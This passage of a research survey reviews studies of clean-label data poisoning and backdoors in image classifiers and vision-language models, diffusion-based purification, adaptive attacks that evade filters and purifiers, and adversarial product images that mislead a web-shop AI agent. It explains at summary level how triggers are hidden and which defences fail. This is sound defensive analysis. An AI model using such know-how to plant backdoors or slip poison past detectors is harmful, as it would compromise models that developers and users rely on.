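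The researchers tested the defences on three reduced datasets, each with 100 natural images per class. They added four generated images for every natural one, bringing each class to 500. The attacker poisoned 20% of the target class, or about 100 images. On the ten-class datasets, this was around 2% of the whole training set. In GDP's main CIFAR-10 experiments, by comparison, the 50 poisons made up only 1% of their class.

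The purifier was DataElixir, which rewrites suspicious training images with a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | After DataElixir | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 98.27% | 78.28% | 20% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, reduced | 72.44% | 51.20% | 29% |
| CelebA (faces), reduced | 97.56% | 81.50% | 16% |

In its developers' tests, DataElixir reduced the success rate of a clean-label backdoor on the full CIFAR-10 dataset from 98.98% to 1.91%. The hidden signal may not be the only cause of this large contrast. DataElixir relies on a classifier trained on the suspect data, which is likely to be less accurate when trained on 500 images per class, most of them generated, than on 5,000 photographs per class. The researchers did not test DataElixir against any older attack on the same reduced datasets, which would have shown whether it still works under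 those conditions. They also don't report how many poisoned images it found, how it affected clean accuracy or which diffusion model it used.

InvLBA therefore provides the most direct evidence that a signal inserted during generation can survive diffusion purification, but the evidence comes from one purifier, DataElixir, and three small datasets. DataElixir does not alter images that it classifies as benign, so a test with a purifier that treats every image would have been informative. So would a test with JPEG compression, which stopped several pixel-based attacks in the tests by Branch and colleagues.

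Neural Cleanse did not flag any of the three backdoored models. It searches for an unusually small change, which a signal spread across the whole picture may not match. Neural Cleanse had also missed Sleeper Agent, an attack on natural images, so this failure is weak evidence about the effect of generating the poison.

The researchers also tested whether people could see the signal. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked them to pick the poisoned one. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. On average, participants missed the poisoned image 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing. These participants saw the finished poisons, whereas the annotators in the GDP study saw the images before the attacker changed their pixels. The result is good evidence that manual inspection would not find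 the poisons, but the experiment did not test whether software could.

The main tests favoured the attacker, who could tune the signal on the developer's original photographs and with a network of the same architecture as the victim's. When the victim used one of three other architectures, attack success on the reduced datasets ranged from 50.00% to 98.19%. The signal was also less effective on a dataset of 196 car models, where it succeeded 39.91% of the time even with a matching architecture.

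To activate the backdoor, an attacker also has to put the signal into a test image. InvLBA creates its signal by altering the compressed version of an image, so it suits an attacker who can submit an edited file. The paper does not test a version that someone could attach to a real object, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

### Why older attacks weaken on generated images

The same study found that attacks can work poorly when they add a signal to the pixels of an already generated image. It tested six older attacks first on natural images and then on images produced by augmentation, with 20% of the target class poisoned in both cases. The table shows average attack success over six datasets.

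| Attack | Natural images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, with correct labels | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| LC (label-consistent attack) | 2.43% | 1.81% |
| Refool | 6.04% | 3.84% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |
| InvLBA | – | 71.74% |

Five of the six older attacks became weaker, but four of the six had hardly worked before. A classifier with ten classes will sometimes pick the attacker's class by mistake, so a success rate of a few per cent may not involve a backdoor. The evidence for a real decline comes mainly from Narcissus and COMBAT, which both tune a faint trigger using another classifier. COMBAT's success rate fell sharply on four of the six datasets, for example from 44.77% to 17.31% on faces. Narcissus's stayed about the same on faces, at 73.20% and 75.20%, but it lost most of its effect on two of the other datasets.

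These low baselines also exaggerate InvLBA's lead. The researchers kept the older attacks faint enough to be invisible and used only about 30 to 100 natural images per class, depending on the dataset. Sleeper Agent did much better in its developers' tests, which used the full CIFAR-10 dataset and measured success on images from one source class, whereas the InvLBA comparison used images from every class except the target.

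Their explanation starts from how a clean-label backdoor works. If a picture of a ship has the label "ship" and also carries a trigger, the network can learn the label from the ship and ignore the trigger. An attack works better if the trigger makes the ship harder to recognise, because the network then has more reason to rely on the trigger. The researchers measure this with what they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity (APS):

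APS = average of f_c(x + P(x))

Here x is an image of the target class c, P(x) is the change made by the trigger, and f_c is a clean classifier's confidence in the correct class. A low value means the trigger hides much of what identifies the object. APS is one term in an upper bound on the attack's error, and the researchers argue that it is the only term that depends on whether the images are natural or generated. They then measured APS on two datasets.

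| Dataset | Pixel trigger, natural images | Pixel trigger, generated images | InvLBA, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes, reduced | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Pets | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The measurements only partly support the explanation. On the ImageNet images, APS rose from 0.33 to 0.45 and COMBAT's success fell from 40.89% to 14.89%, as expected. On Pets, APS rose by just 0.01, yet COMBAT's success fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. InvLBA had a higher APS on the ImageNet images than pixel triggers had on natural ones, but it succeeded far more often. Something else must contribute, possibly the difference between training and testing. In the augmented datasets, the pixel trigger appears only on generated pictures during training but has to work on natural ones afterwards. The theory doesn't resolve this either, because raising an upper limit on an error doesn't necessarily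 raise the error itself.

These results need not contradict the GDP experiments, in which generated base images made existing attacks stronger, because the two studies used generated images differently. Souri and colleagues steered generation towards images that were already close to effective poisons and then kept the most promising ones. The augmentation images in the InvLBA study came from a process designed to produce useful training data, without regard to the attack.

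The attacks also work through different mechanisms. COMBAT and Narcissus place a trigger in the training images, where it competes with the object as a feature the network can learn. GDP's backdoor leaves the trigger out of the training images and uses pixel changes to steer the network's training updates in the direction the attacker wants. A picture that shows its object clearly could therefore be a poor image to add a trigger to but still a good base image for GDP. The GDP annotators found the generated images slightly easier to name than natural ones, which fits the idea that generated images tend to be typical examples of their class.

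The available evidence suggests that generated images help when the attacker adapts the generation to the attack. It also suggests that adding an old trigger to an ordinary generated image can weaken the attack, so it doesn't support a general claim that generated images make better poisons.

### CBV and vision-language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models take an image, often with a question, and answer in sentences. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a clean-label backdoor on four of these models. The backdoor was meant to make a model describe people as dogs whenever the trigger was present, so that it would caption a photograph of a family at dinner as dogs sharing a meal.

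Earlier backdoors for these models changed the text paired with the poisoned images, and a reviewer could notice the mismatch. CBV leaves the text unchanged and partly regenerates each poisoned image with Stable Diffusion, steering the result towards the features of an image that carries the trigger. It changes only the region that matters most to the image's content, because noise in a plain background is easy to see.

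The table shows attack success with 5% of the training data poisoned. The comparison column gives the best result among five older clean-label attacks, all developed for image or video classifiers.

| Model | Captions, CBV | Captions, best older attack | Questions, CBV | Questions, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 85.77% | 11.54% | 84.89% | 10.15% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 11.96% | 85.87% | 10.65% |
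| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 84.12% | 12.46% | 83.58% | 13.54% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.71% | 14.58% | 85.55% | 11.81% |

Most attacks that altered the text succeeded between 87% and 95% of the time, so keeping the text correct lowered the attacker's success rate only slightly. The attacker did not need to know the victim's model, since Guo and colleagues prepared the images with CLIP and used the same approach for all four victim models. On LLaVA, the attack still succeeded about 60% of the time at a 2% poison rate.

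The poisoning slightly reduced performance in normal use. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 1 to 3.5 percentage points. On LLaVA, a standard score for caption quality fell from 131.20 to 121.08. A developer comparing the model with a clean version might notice the drop in caption quality, but would have no particular reason to suspect poisoning.

The evidence that the poisoned images look natural is weaker than it is for InvLBA. Guo and colleagues show examples and calculate image-similarity scores, but they report no test with human participants. On one measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the poisoned images scored 0.71 against their originals. Many therefore differ visibly from the originals, and they can pass unnoticed only if a reviewer doesn't have the originals for comparison.

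Guo and colleagues tested four defences:

- Fine-pruning did not affect the attack when it removed up to 10% of the neurons, by which point the model's normal performance had begun to decline. They describe it as removing neurons with large weights, whereas the standard version removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, so the result may not carry over to the standard method.
- TIJO, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger by optimising over both image and text, detected only about 30% of the backdoors. They attribute this to the trigger, a complex pattern covering the image, which is harder to reconstruct than a patch.
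- STRIP gave largely overlapping results for triggered and clean inputs.
- Neural Cleanse gave low anomaly scores to both.

All four methods examine the trained model or the images submitted to it, and those images carry the trigger pattern. None examines the training images that contain the poison made with Stable Diffusion. The appendix, which contains the STRIP and Neural Cleanse tests, adds no training-set filter or purifier. The results therefore show that the finished backdoor is hard to detect with these methods, but not that a developer who cleaned the data first would have missed the poison.

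Guo and colleagues conclude that even the best current defence fails against CBV, but their experiments don't fully support this. They attribute TIJO's failure to the complexity of the trigger, which an attacker could also use without a diffusion model. When they replaced the trigger with a simple patch, attack success on captions fell only from 84.27% to 78.40%. They don't report running TIJO against the patch version, which would have shown how much of the evasion came from the original trigger.

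### Whether HalluProbe would help

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, presents a newer detector for vision-language models. It starts from the observation that poisoned training text can bias a model towards the attacker's word even without the trigger. If many training captions wrongly mention dogs, the model becomes biased towards mentioning a dog whatever the picture shows, though clear visual evidence normally hides this bias.

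HalluProbe brings it out by adding heavy noise to clean photographs, so that the model has to guess, and favouring the words that become more likely as the picture degrades. It compares the resulting description with one produced by a method that suppresses such guesses, and keeps the words that appear only in the first. It repeats this for 100 photographs and calculates

S = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the most common and second most common words collected. A clean model tends to guess different words for different pictures, so the two shares are close. If "dog" made up 6% of the collected words and the next word 2%, S would be 0.04. That is above the threshold of 0.023, so HalluProbe would flag the model.

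Across three models and six attacks, HalluProbe correctly classified between 87.50% and 97.92% of the models it tested. Each test used 24 backdoored and 24 clean models, and the detector wrongly flagged one or two of the clean ones. It needs no training data or example of the trigger, but it does need the model's internal scores for each possible word, which a company using the model through a paid interface may not have.

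CBV was not among the six attacks. Guo and colleagues focus on attacks that change the text, and clean-label poison may leave a weaker bias for HalluProbe to find. If the attacker alters only images, the training captions mention dogs no more often than before. The paper's appendix suggests that amplifying the model's guesses further might still expose the target word, and that defences that monitor the model in use may suit clean-label attacks better. It reports no experiment on either idea, although the two papers have the same lead author.

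The same paper describes two methods, BYE and TCAP, that look for poisoned samples by finding unusual patterns in a vision-language model's attention. These come closer to the missing test because they examine the fine-tuning data. Both did well against simple patches but missed many backdoors triggered by a colour shift. On Qwen3-VL, for instance, BYE detected 23 of 24 models backdoored with a patch but only 5 of 24 with the colour trigger. Neither result involves diffusion-made poison, but the colour result suggests that a method that looks for attention to one small region may struggle with a signal spread across the picture.

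### When the generator itself supplies the poison

InvLBA requires the attacker to control the augmentation. *Data-Chain Backdoor* instead considers an attacker who publishes a compromised diffusion model, waits for a developer to download it and never has access to the developer's dataset. When the developer uses ordinary prompts to request images of one particular class, the model produces correct-looking pictures that contain a hidden trigger. The developer labels these pictures correctly and trains a classifier on them, and the classifier learns the backdoor.

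A defence that rejects synthetic images is no use here because the developer wants those images. Checking the labels doesn't help either, because they are correct.

The researchers trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with a trigger in all or half of the target-class images. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of photographs and generated images. The resulting poison rates were 5% and 2.5% of the classifier's training set. The table compares the attack's success with that of putting the same triggers directly into photographs at those rates.

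| Trigger | Photographs, 5% | Through the generator, 5% | Photographs, 2.5% | Through the generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (faint stripes) | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| LC | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |

At the higher rate, the simpler triggers passed through the generator intact, while COMBAT and Narcissus, which depend on fine detail, lost about 23% and 36% of their effect. Similarly, ECLIPSE's diffusion purification step removed fine patterns but left broad ones largely effective. In both cases, a diffusion model has to reproduce the image and tends to smooth away some detail as noise. Models such as Stable Diffusion lose more detail when they compress the image. An attacker using a generator therefore has reason to choose broader signals, which are also the ones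 that diffusion purifiers remove least effectively.

The attack was weaker on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the stripes succeeded 66.8% of the time through the generator and 75.6% in photographs. The figures were 51.6% and 74.5% for a version of COMBAT that the researchers had adapted to survive generation. Training such a generator took 393 GPU-hours, so they also tried altering an existing copy of Stable Diffusion, which took about one GPU-hour. A straightforward attempt with COMBAT succeeded only 2.5% of the time, but the adapted trigger and a modified training method raised this to 46.5%. The shorter computing time makes the threat more realistic, since an attacker doesn't need the resources of a company that builds image generators.

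The developer would also have reason to be satisfied with the generated data, because it improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on photographs scored 93.8%, while those trained with images from the poisoned generators scored slightly above 94%. The gain was larger when photographs were scarce. With five photographs and 800 generated images per class, clean accuracy rose by more than ten points, and the backdoor still transferred.

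The researchers write that poisoning left image quality close to that of a clean generator. This is consistent with FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones, which was between 8.99 and 9.47 at the higher poison rate and 9.03 for the clean model. But the Inception Score, a second measure, rose from 10.03 to 16.01 with the stripes and also increased noticeably with three of the other four triggers, including the adapted COMBAT. It hardly changed on the larger images. A developer with a trustworthy generator for comparison might have noticed something odd about the CIFAR-10 models, but one with only a single downloaded model would have no baseline.

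The study tested two defences, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, on classifiers trained with images from the altered Stable Diffusion. No level of pruning gave both high clean accuracy and low attack success, and Neural Cleanse flagged neither of the two backdoors. The adapted COMBAT trigger had a lower anomaly score when inserted through the generator than the original attack had. The study did not test any filter or purifier on the generated images.

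Standard filters might struggle at the higher poison rate. If every generated image of the target class carries the trigger, poison makes up half of that class, and Tamang found that both activation clustering and spectral signatures failed at that share on CIFAR-10. Those poisons had false labels, so the comparison is indirect. A developer who generated the images also knows which ones came from the generator, information that those filters don't use. They could measure how far the generated images differ from the photographs in each class and look for a class with an unusually large or consistent difference. This would need some trusted photographs of every class, and nobody appears to have tested it against this attack.

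*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar threat, with traffic signs among its test cases. The attacker also publishes a compromised generator, which adds malicious images to the output for a chosen class at a rate the attacker sets. The paper reports high attack success in classifiers trained on the generated data. The generator behaves like a clean one until partway through generation, when the harmful behaviour begins.

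That timing matters for defences designed to protect diffusion models. Aiken and colleagues divide these defences into those that look for anomalies in the starting noise, those that try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and those that inspect the generated images. Many earlier attacks needed a special pattern in the starting noise, which the first group could detect, but TEMPO-Diffusion does not. Some defences in the third group look for repeated or unusually similar images, because older backdoors often made a generator produce one fixed picture. TEMPO-Diffusion can place its pattern at several positions in many different pictures, which should make repetition harder to find. A developer may have more success looking for a small feature that recurs across otherwise different images of one class.

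## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

Most of the attackers described so far made their poison without planning for the defence, so a defence that stopped them may fail against an attacker who does. For instance, JPEG compression stopped three attacks in the tests by Branch and colleagues, but those attacks were not designed to survive compression.

Adaptive attacks address this gap, but their results can mislead too. An adaptive test measures a defence only against the best attack the researchers found, so a half-hearted search makes the defence look stronger than it is. The researchers have often invented the defence themselves. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of an honest effort to break one's own defence as a common pitfall.

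### Filters and coordinated poison

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that an informed attacker could get past a broad range of filters. It appeared two years before Ho and colleagues published their diffusion model. The study tested five filters against availability poisoning of simple linear classifiers, one that detected spam in the Enron email collection and one that sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and added poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean training set.

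| Filter | Samples it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that depart from the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

With such filters in place, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could evade the filters, so a developer who had tested only those would have concluded that filtering worked.

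Some filters failed because the attacker coordinated the poisons. If six poisons lie at almost the same point, far from all other data, each has five close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps them all, although it would discard any one of them alone. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way. If an attacker adds 30 poisons to a class of 1,000 samples, all 10 units from the class average, the average moves by only about 0.3 units and the poisons remain outliers. Against these filters, Koh and colleagues' attacker searched for the most harmful poisons that stayed within the filter's limits.

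The poisoned samples did not need to have a high loss, which defeats the loss filter. Stronger regularisation, a common way to limit the influence of single samples, could make the classifier more vulnerable.

So evasion did not require a generative model. A diffusion model can make the poisons look natural, which these filters don't measure. Koh and colleagues note that poisons that pass the filters may still look odd to a human expert.

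Their results don't transfer directly to the image filters discussed earlier. In a linear text classifier, the attacker can set the features, such as word counts, and chooses the labels. An attacker can influence latent features only indirectly, through the network that the defender trains. Qi and colleagues' attacks nevertheless got past four latent-feature filters, although they relied on some false labels. An attacker limited to clean-label poison has less freedom than the attackers in either study.

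### ECLIPSE against its own adaptive poison

Purifiers have been tested against fewer informed attackers at training time. Wang and colleagues designed an adaptive availability attack against their purifier, ECLIPSE. They assumed that the attacker knew the structure of its diffusion model and the purifier's later steps, which turn some images grey and add fresh noise. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two victim networks, where higher accuracy means a better defence.

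| Defence | ResNet-18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.93% | 24.02% |
| Grey conversion | 34.42% | 41.60% |
| AVATAR, an older diffusion purifier | 67.95% | 65.22% |
| JPEG compression | 80.98% | 78.46% |
| Adversarial training | 82.76% | 80.58% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.62% | 80.11% |

Wang and colleagues take the last row as evidence that ECLIPSE withstands adaptive attacks, but this evidence is weak because the attacker seems to have gained very little from knowing the defence. An informed attacker can always ignore what they know, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one. Against ECLIPSE on ResNet-18, the adaptive attack did about as well as two ordinary attacks, EM and REM, which left accuracy at 82.80% and 82.72%. Against AVATAR, it did much worse than EM, which left accuracy at 27.45%.

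The design of the attack may explain this. Wang and colleagues converted the network inside the diffusion model into an image classifier and tuned the poison against that. They included the grey conversion and the fresh noise in the tuning, but not the purification step itself, which adds noise and then removes it. The poison did resist grey conversion, which the tuning had included.

JPEG compression and adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed images, also restored accuracy to around 80%, but the attack had not targeted either. Other researchers designed an attack called REM to defeat adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, adversarial training reached only 60.80% accuracy against REM, its lowest score among the nine attacks. An attack designed to counter the defence in use can evidently do more damage than the one ECLIPSE faced.

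### When a failed attack proves little

Researchers have studied weak adaptive tests in more detail for purifiers that clean test inputs. Most attacks on these purifiers use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. If the defence makes its gradients useless without removing the classifier's weakness, the attack fails even though a different one could succeed. Researchers call this gradient masking.

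Räber and colleagues found a clear case in Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images. They placed it in front of an ImageNet classifier and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy with Hyperprior |
|---|---|
| None | 78.73% |
| Ignores the defence | 48.76% |
| Uses the defence's own gradients | 78.84% |
| Treats the defence as if it changed nothing when computing gradients | 10.94% |
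| Takes gradients from a network trained to imitate the defence | 0.98% |

The defence's apparent complete success in the third row is suspect, because an attacker with full access did worse than one who ignored the defence. Räber and colleagues then replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, and the attack did no worse, so the gradients had contained almost no useful information. The last row shows that the defence gave little protection.

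A test can also stop too early. The next table shows results at the same bound for CRDR, another compression network. Users can adjust how realistic CRDR's reconstructions look.

| Attack steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

A researcher who stopped after 10 steps would report almost twice the accuracy that remained after 400. The realistic version held up better throughout, keeping 31% of its original accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% for the other version. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions give genuine protection because they replace lost detail with plausible new detail and keep images close to those the classifier knows. The same effect may help diffusion purifiers, because they also produce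 realistic images.

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test thoroughly because they are slow. Räber and colleagues report that a purifier Lee and Kim published in 2023 takes more than an hour to process 100 images on one consumer graphics card, or at least 36 seconds per image. An attack with 400 steps and one purification per step would therefore take at least four hours per image, even before computing gradients. Räber and colleagues quote published ImageNet accuracies of 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, but both come from attacks of only 10 steps. CRDR's results suggest that longer attacks could lower these accuracies considerably. In their own small test of Lee and Kim's purifier, at 8/255, Räber and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 20%.

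A diffusion purifier adds different noise each time it runs, so a pixel change that helps the attacker on one run may not help on the next. The attacker has to average over several runs at each step, which multiplies the computation needed. A test that averages over too few runs can again make the defence look strong.

Faster purifiers make better tests possible. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports a purifier that takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with about 47 seconds for a version of Lee and Kim's method, both on a more powerful processor. The purifier needs so few steps that a tester can compute gradients through the entire process. The paper claims a record accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with changes of up to 4/255, so the classifier still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong.

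### One attack against many purifiers

An attacker may not need to know which purifier the defender uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* built attacks using one stand-in, a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and tested them unchanged on eight other purifiers. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong after purification for six of the eight. The test used 500 images and a perturbation bound of 4/255.

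| Purifier | Attack ignores purification | Attack treats purifier as changing nothing | Attack uses the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

DiffPure's results depend heavily on the quality of the test. The classifier got 4.8% of the purified images wrong without any attack, so the 6.0% in the first column suggests almost perfect protection. DiffPure still looks like a fairly good defence in the middle column, where the attack simplifies how it computes gradients, but not in the last column.

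The stand-in attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on average across all eight purifiers, compared with about 16% for the attack that ignored purification. The stand-in attack also defeated JPEG compression, although the attacker had prepared the images for a diffusion purifier. A perturbation built to survive one form of cleaning can evidently survive quite different ones, so keeping the choice of purifier secret gives a developer limited protection.

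The attack needs a good stand-in for the unknown purifier. When the researchers used a simple blur instead, the attack succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. They also placed the same classifier behind every purifier and gave the attacker full access to it, so these results apply only when the attacker knows the classifier. An attacker facing an unknown classifier might do worse.

### Web pages shown to AI agents

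Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on larger images with several elements. An AI agent built on a vision-language model had to choose the requested product from the five shown on a web-shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The bound on the alteration was 64/255, which allows visible changes, but human annotators still recognised the products.

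The table gives the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent chose correctly. Both kinds of attacker knew the agent's model, but only the informed one knew the defence. The second column shows by how many percentage points each defence reduced accuracy on clean pages.

| Defence | Cost on clean pages | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
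| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, stronger Divide-and-Conquer | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The diffusion purifiers also lost accuracy, but they were still far more accurate than JPEG compression and added noise. Divide-and-Conquer uses more noise in the regions the agent's model responds to most, and the stronger version also uses more noise in the rest of the page.

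Lin and colleagues describe the informed-attack figures for diffusion as upper bounds. When they ran the attack on 20 pages for three times as many steps and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the purifier with a fixed noise level and by 2.5 points for ordinary Divide-and-Conquer, so the original attack had not reached its full strength. Averaging over eight noise draws per step instead of two made little difference. They report these checks for only those two purifiers, so the 80.8% for the stronger version, the most impressive result in the table, is among the least tested.

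Purifiers that first estimate how much cleaning an image needs can also fail if the estimate misses the attack. SSNI, for example, chooses a noise level for each image, but its estimate hardly changed when the attacker added a broad, smooth pattern that resembled ordinary content. Against the uninformed attacker, SSNI achieved 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount achieved 75.0%. DataElixir could have a similar problem with poisoned training data, because it also has to identify an image as suspicious before replacing it.

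### Images without a perturbation bound

The attacks on purifiers described so far limit how much each pixel of an existing image can change. An attacker could instead use a diffusion model to generate an adversarial image, such as one that people recognise as a stop sign but a classifier doesn't. Such an image may have no clean original for a purifier to restore.

This matters because Nie and colleagues' theory is most reassuring for small changes, and ECLIPSE is less effective against unbounded ones. Nguyen and colleagues designed their purifier to keep its output fairly close to the input. This preserves the picture when a photograph has been slightly altered, but it could also preserve an image's harmful features when they lie in the object's shape or texture.

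*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes one attack, DiffBreak, that replaces the per-pixel limit with a limit on how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network. DiffBreak succeeded 53.0% of the time against DiffPure and 59.1% on average across the eight purifiers. Both rates were lower than those of the stand-in attack, which keeps the per-pixel limit. The researchers set DiffBreak's limit so that its images differed from the originals as much as the stand-in attack's did. Removing the per-pixel limit therefore did not by itself make the attack stronger. But DiffBreak slightly alters an existing photograph, so its results can't show how a purifier would handle an image generated from scratch.

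### From test inputs to training data

The test-time results show that a purifier can leave enough of a perturbation to affect a neural network, even when the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 4/255. Clean-label poisons often allow larger changes, up to 16/255. A purifier that removed the faint perturbations of older poisons may therefore fail to remove others.

But even if the signal survives purification, the poisoning can still fail. A test-time attacker can measure how each change affects an existing classifier, whereas a poisoner has to predict how a network will learn from the purified poisons along with tens of thousands of clean images, often without knowing the architecture or the other data. Tuning the poison to both the purifier and the training process would be harder and take more computation than any attack in the test-time studies. We therefore can't use an attack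 success rate of 64% against DiffPure at test time to estimate how often poisoning would succeed after the same purification.

At test time, an unlucky draw of noise can ruin the attacker's single image, but a poisoner usually has many images, each of which gets its own noise. If 50 poisons each had a 60% chance of surviving purification (a figure invented for illustration), about 30 would survive, and rarely fewer than 23. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, 25 GDP poisons produced a backdoor that worked 35.28% of the time. Purification would probably weaken many of the poisons rather than destroy some and spare others, so the attack might do worse than this example suggests.

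Good results at test time don't guarantee that a defence will work on poisoned training data either. Wang and colleagues point out that poisons include broad patterns, whereas diffusion purification had mainly targeted the fine perturbations of adversarial examples. When Lin and colleagues tested broad perturbations on their web pages, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained in the product photo after Divide-and-Conquer, but the agent still usually chose the right product. A trained model can work despite a leftover pattern, but a model in training might learn to rely on the pattern if it appears consistently with one label. In the ECLIPSE experiments, broad patterns that survived diffusion ruined classifiers in this way.

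The same reasoning applies to GDP. Souri and colleagues did not tune their poisons to any of the seven defences, so the 16.21% success rate after spectral signatures is not an upper limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. Poisons adapted to pass the filter might be less potent, and only an experiment could show by how much.

Unlike a test-time attacker, a poisoner must act first, choosing images before the developer cleans the data, perhaps years before. The developer can then use a purifier that didn't exist when the images were uploaded, or combine several defences, and the poisoner can't revise images the developer has already collected.

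## Evidence from image-protection tools, text data and reported incidents

Artists who post poisoned pictures online also have to act before the developer does. Image-protection tools make small changes to people's own images so that generative models learn badly from them. These changes are in effect poison, and because the tools are public, anyone can study the changes and try to remove them. Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on diffusion-made poison, because the tools optimise changes to existing photographs and artworks against diffusion models instead of using those models to generate new images.

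### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (2023) presents a tool that artists can use to corrupt what a text-to-image model learns about a particular word. To corrupt the word "dog", for example, the tool uses a diffusion model to generate reference pictures, called anchors, of something else, such as cats. It then makes small changes to natural pictures of dogs so that their latent features resemble those of the anchors. A person still sees a dog captioned "dog", but a model that trains on enough of these pictures begins to associate the word with cats.

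The generated cats only guide the changes to the natural pictures, so they never enter the training set. GDP instead uses the generated picture as the base image.

Ordinary filters did poorly against Nightshade in its developers' tests. A filter that discards images with unusually high training loss caught 47% of the poisoned images, and one that checks whether images match their captions caught fewer than 32%. According to the paper, any such filter would also have to process millions or billions of images, and the attack needs only a small number of poisoned images to work.

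The paper also argues that detection wouldn't defeat the tool's purpose. A developer who finds and discards a protected picture has done what the artist wanted, but an attacker planting a backdoor gains nothing from poison that a developer discards. So even if developers learn to spot protected pictures easily, a covert attack might still be hard to find.

### LightShed and other ways to remove protection

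Nightshade's public release gave defenders an unusual advantage, because they can run the tool on clean pictures to produce as many poisoned examples as they need. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a detector, which recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed then cleans an image. The network suppresses the picture's content and amplifies the hidden pattern, which lets it estimate the perturbation δ̂. It subtracts this estimate from the protected image x:

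x_clean = x − δ̂

Subtraction works only if there is a separate change to undo, so it would not help if the harmful signal is part of a generated image's content.

The gap between 47% and 99.98% shows how much it helps to have examples of the attack, which a developer facing a private attack would lack. GDP's code is public, so a developer could use it to make training examples for a detector. But GDP tunes its pixel changes to a chosen target or trigger, so they may not share a pattern as recognisable as Nightshade's. Foerster and colleagues report that one LightShed model can recognise the output of several protection tools, which suggests that a detector might also catch a new poison that resembles a known one.

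Other teams have removed protection without a specialised detector. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that researchers found two methods that showed promise against Glaze, a tool from the Nightshade team that stops models from imitating an artist's style. One was DiffPure, and the other adds noise to a picture and enlarges it with Stable Diffusion. The Glaze team replied that both methods reduced image quality, and released version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. *GLEAN* then trained a remover on that version and reported promising results. Updating Glaze could better protect an artist's new pictures, but not the copies that others had already downloaded.

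Removing these perturbations may have become even easier since then. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-editing models can defeat them, and warns that the threat may grow as such models improve.

### Poisons against textual inversion

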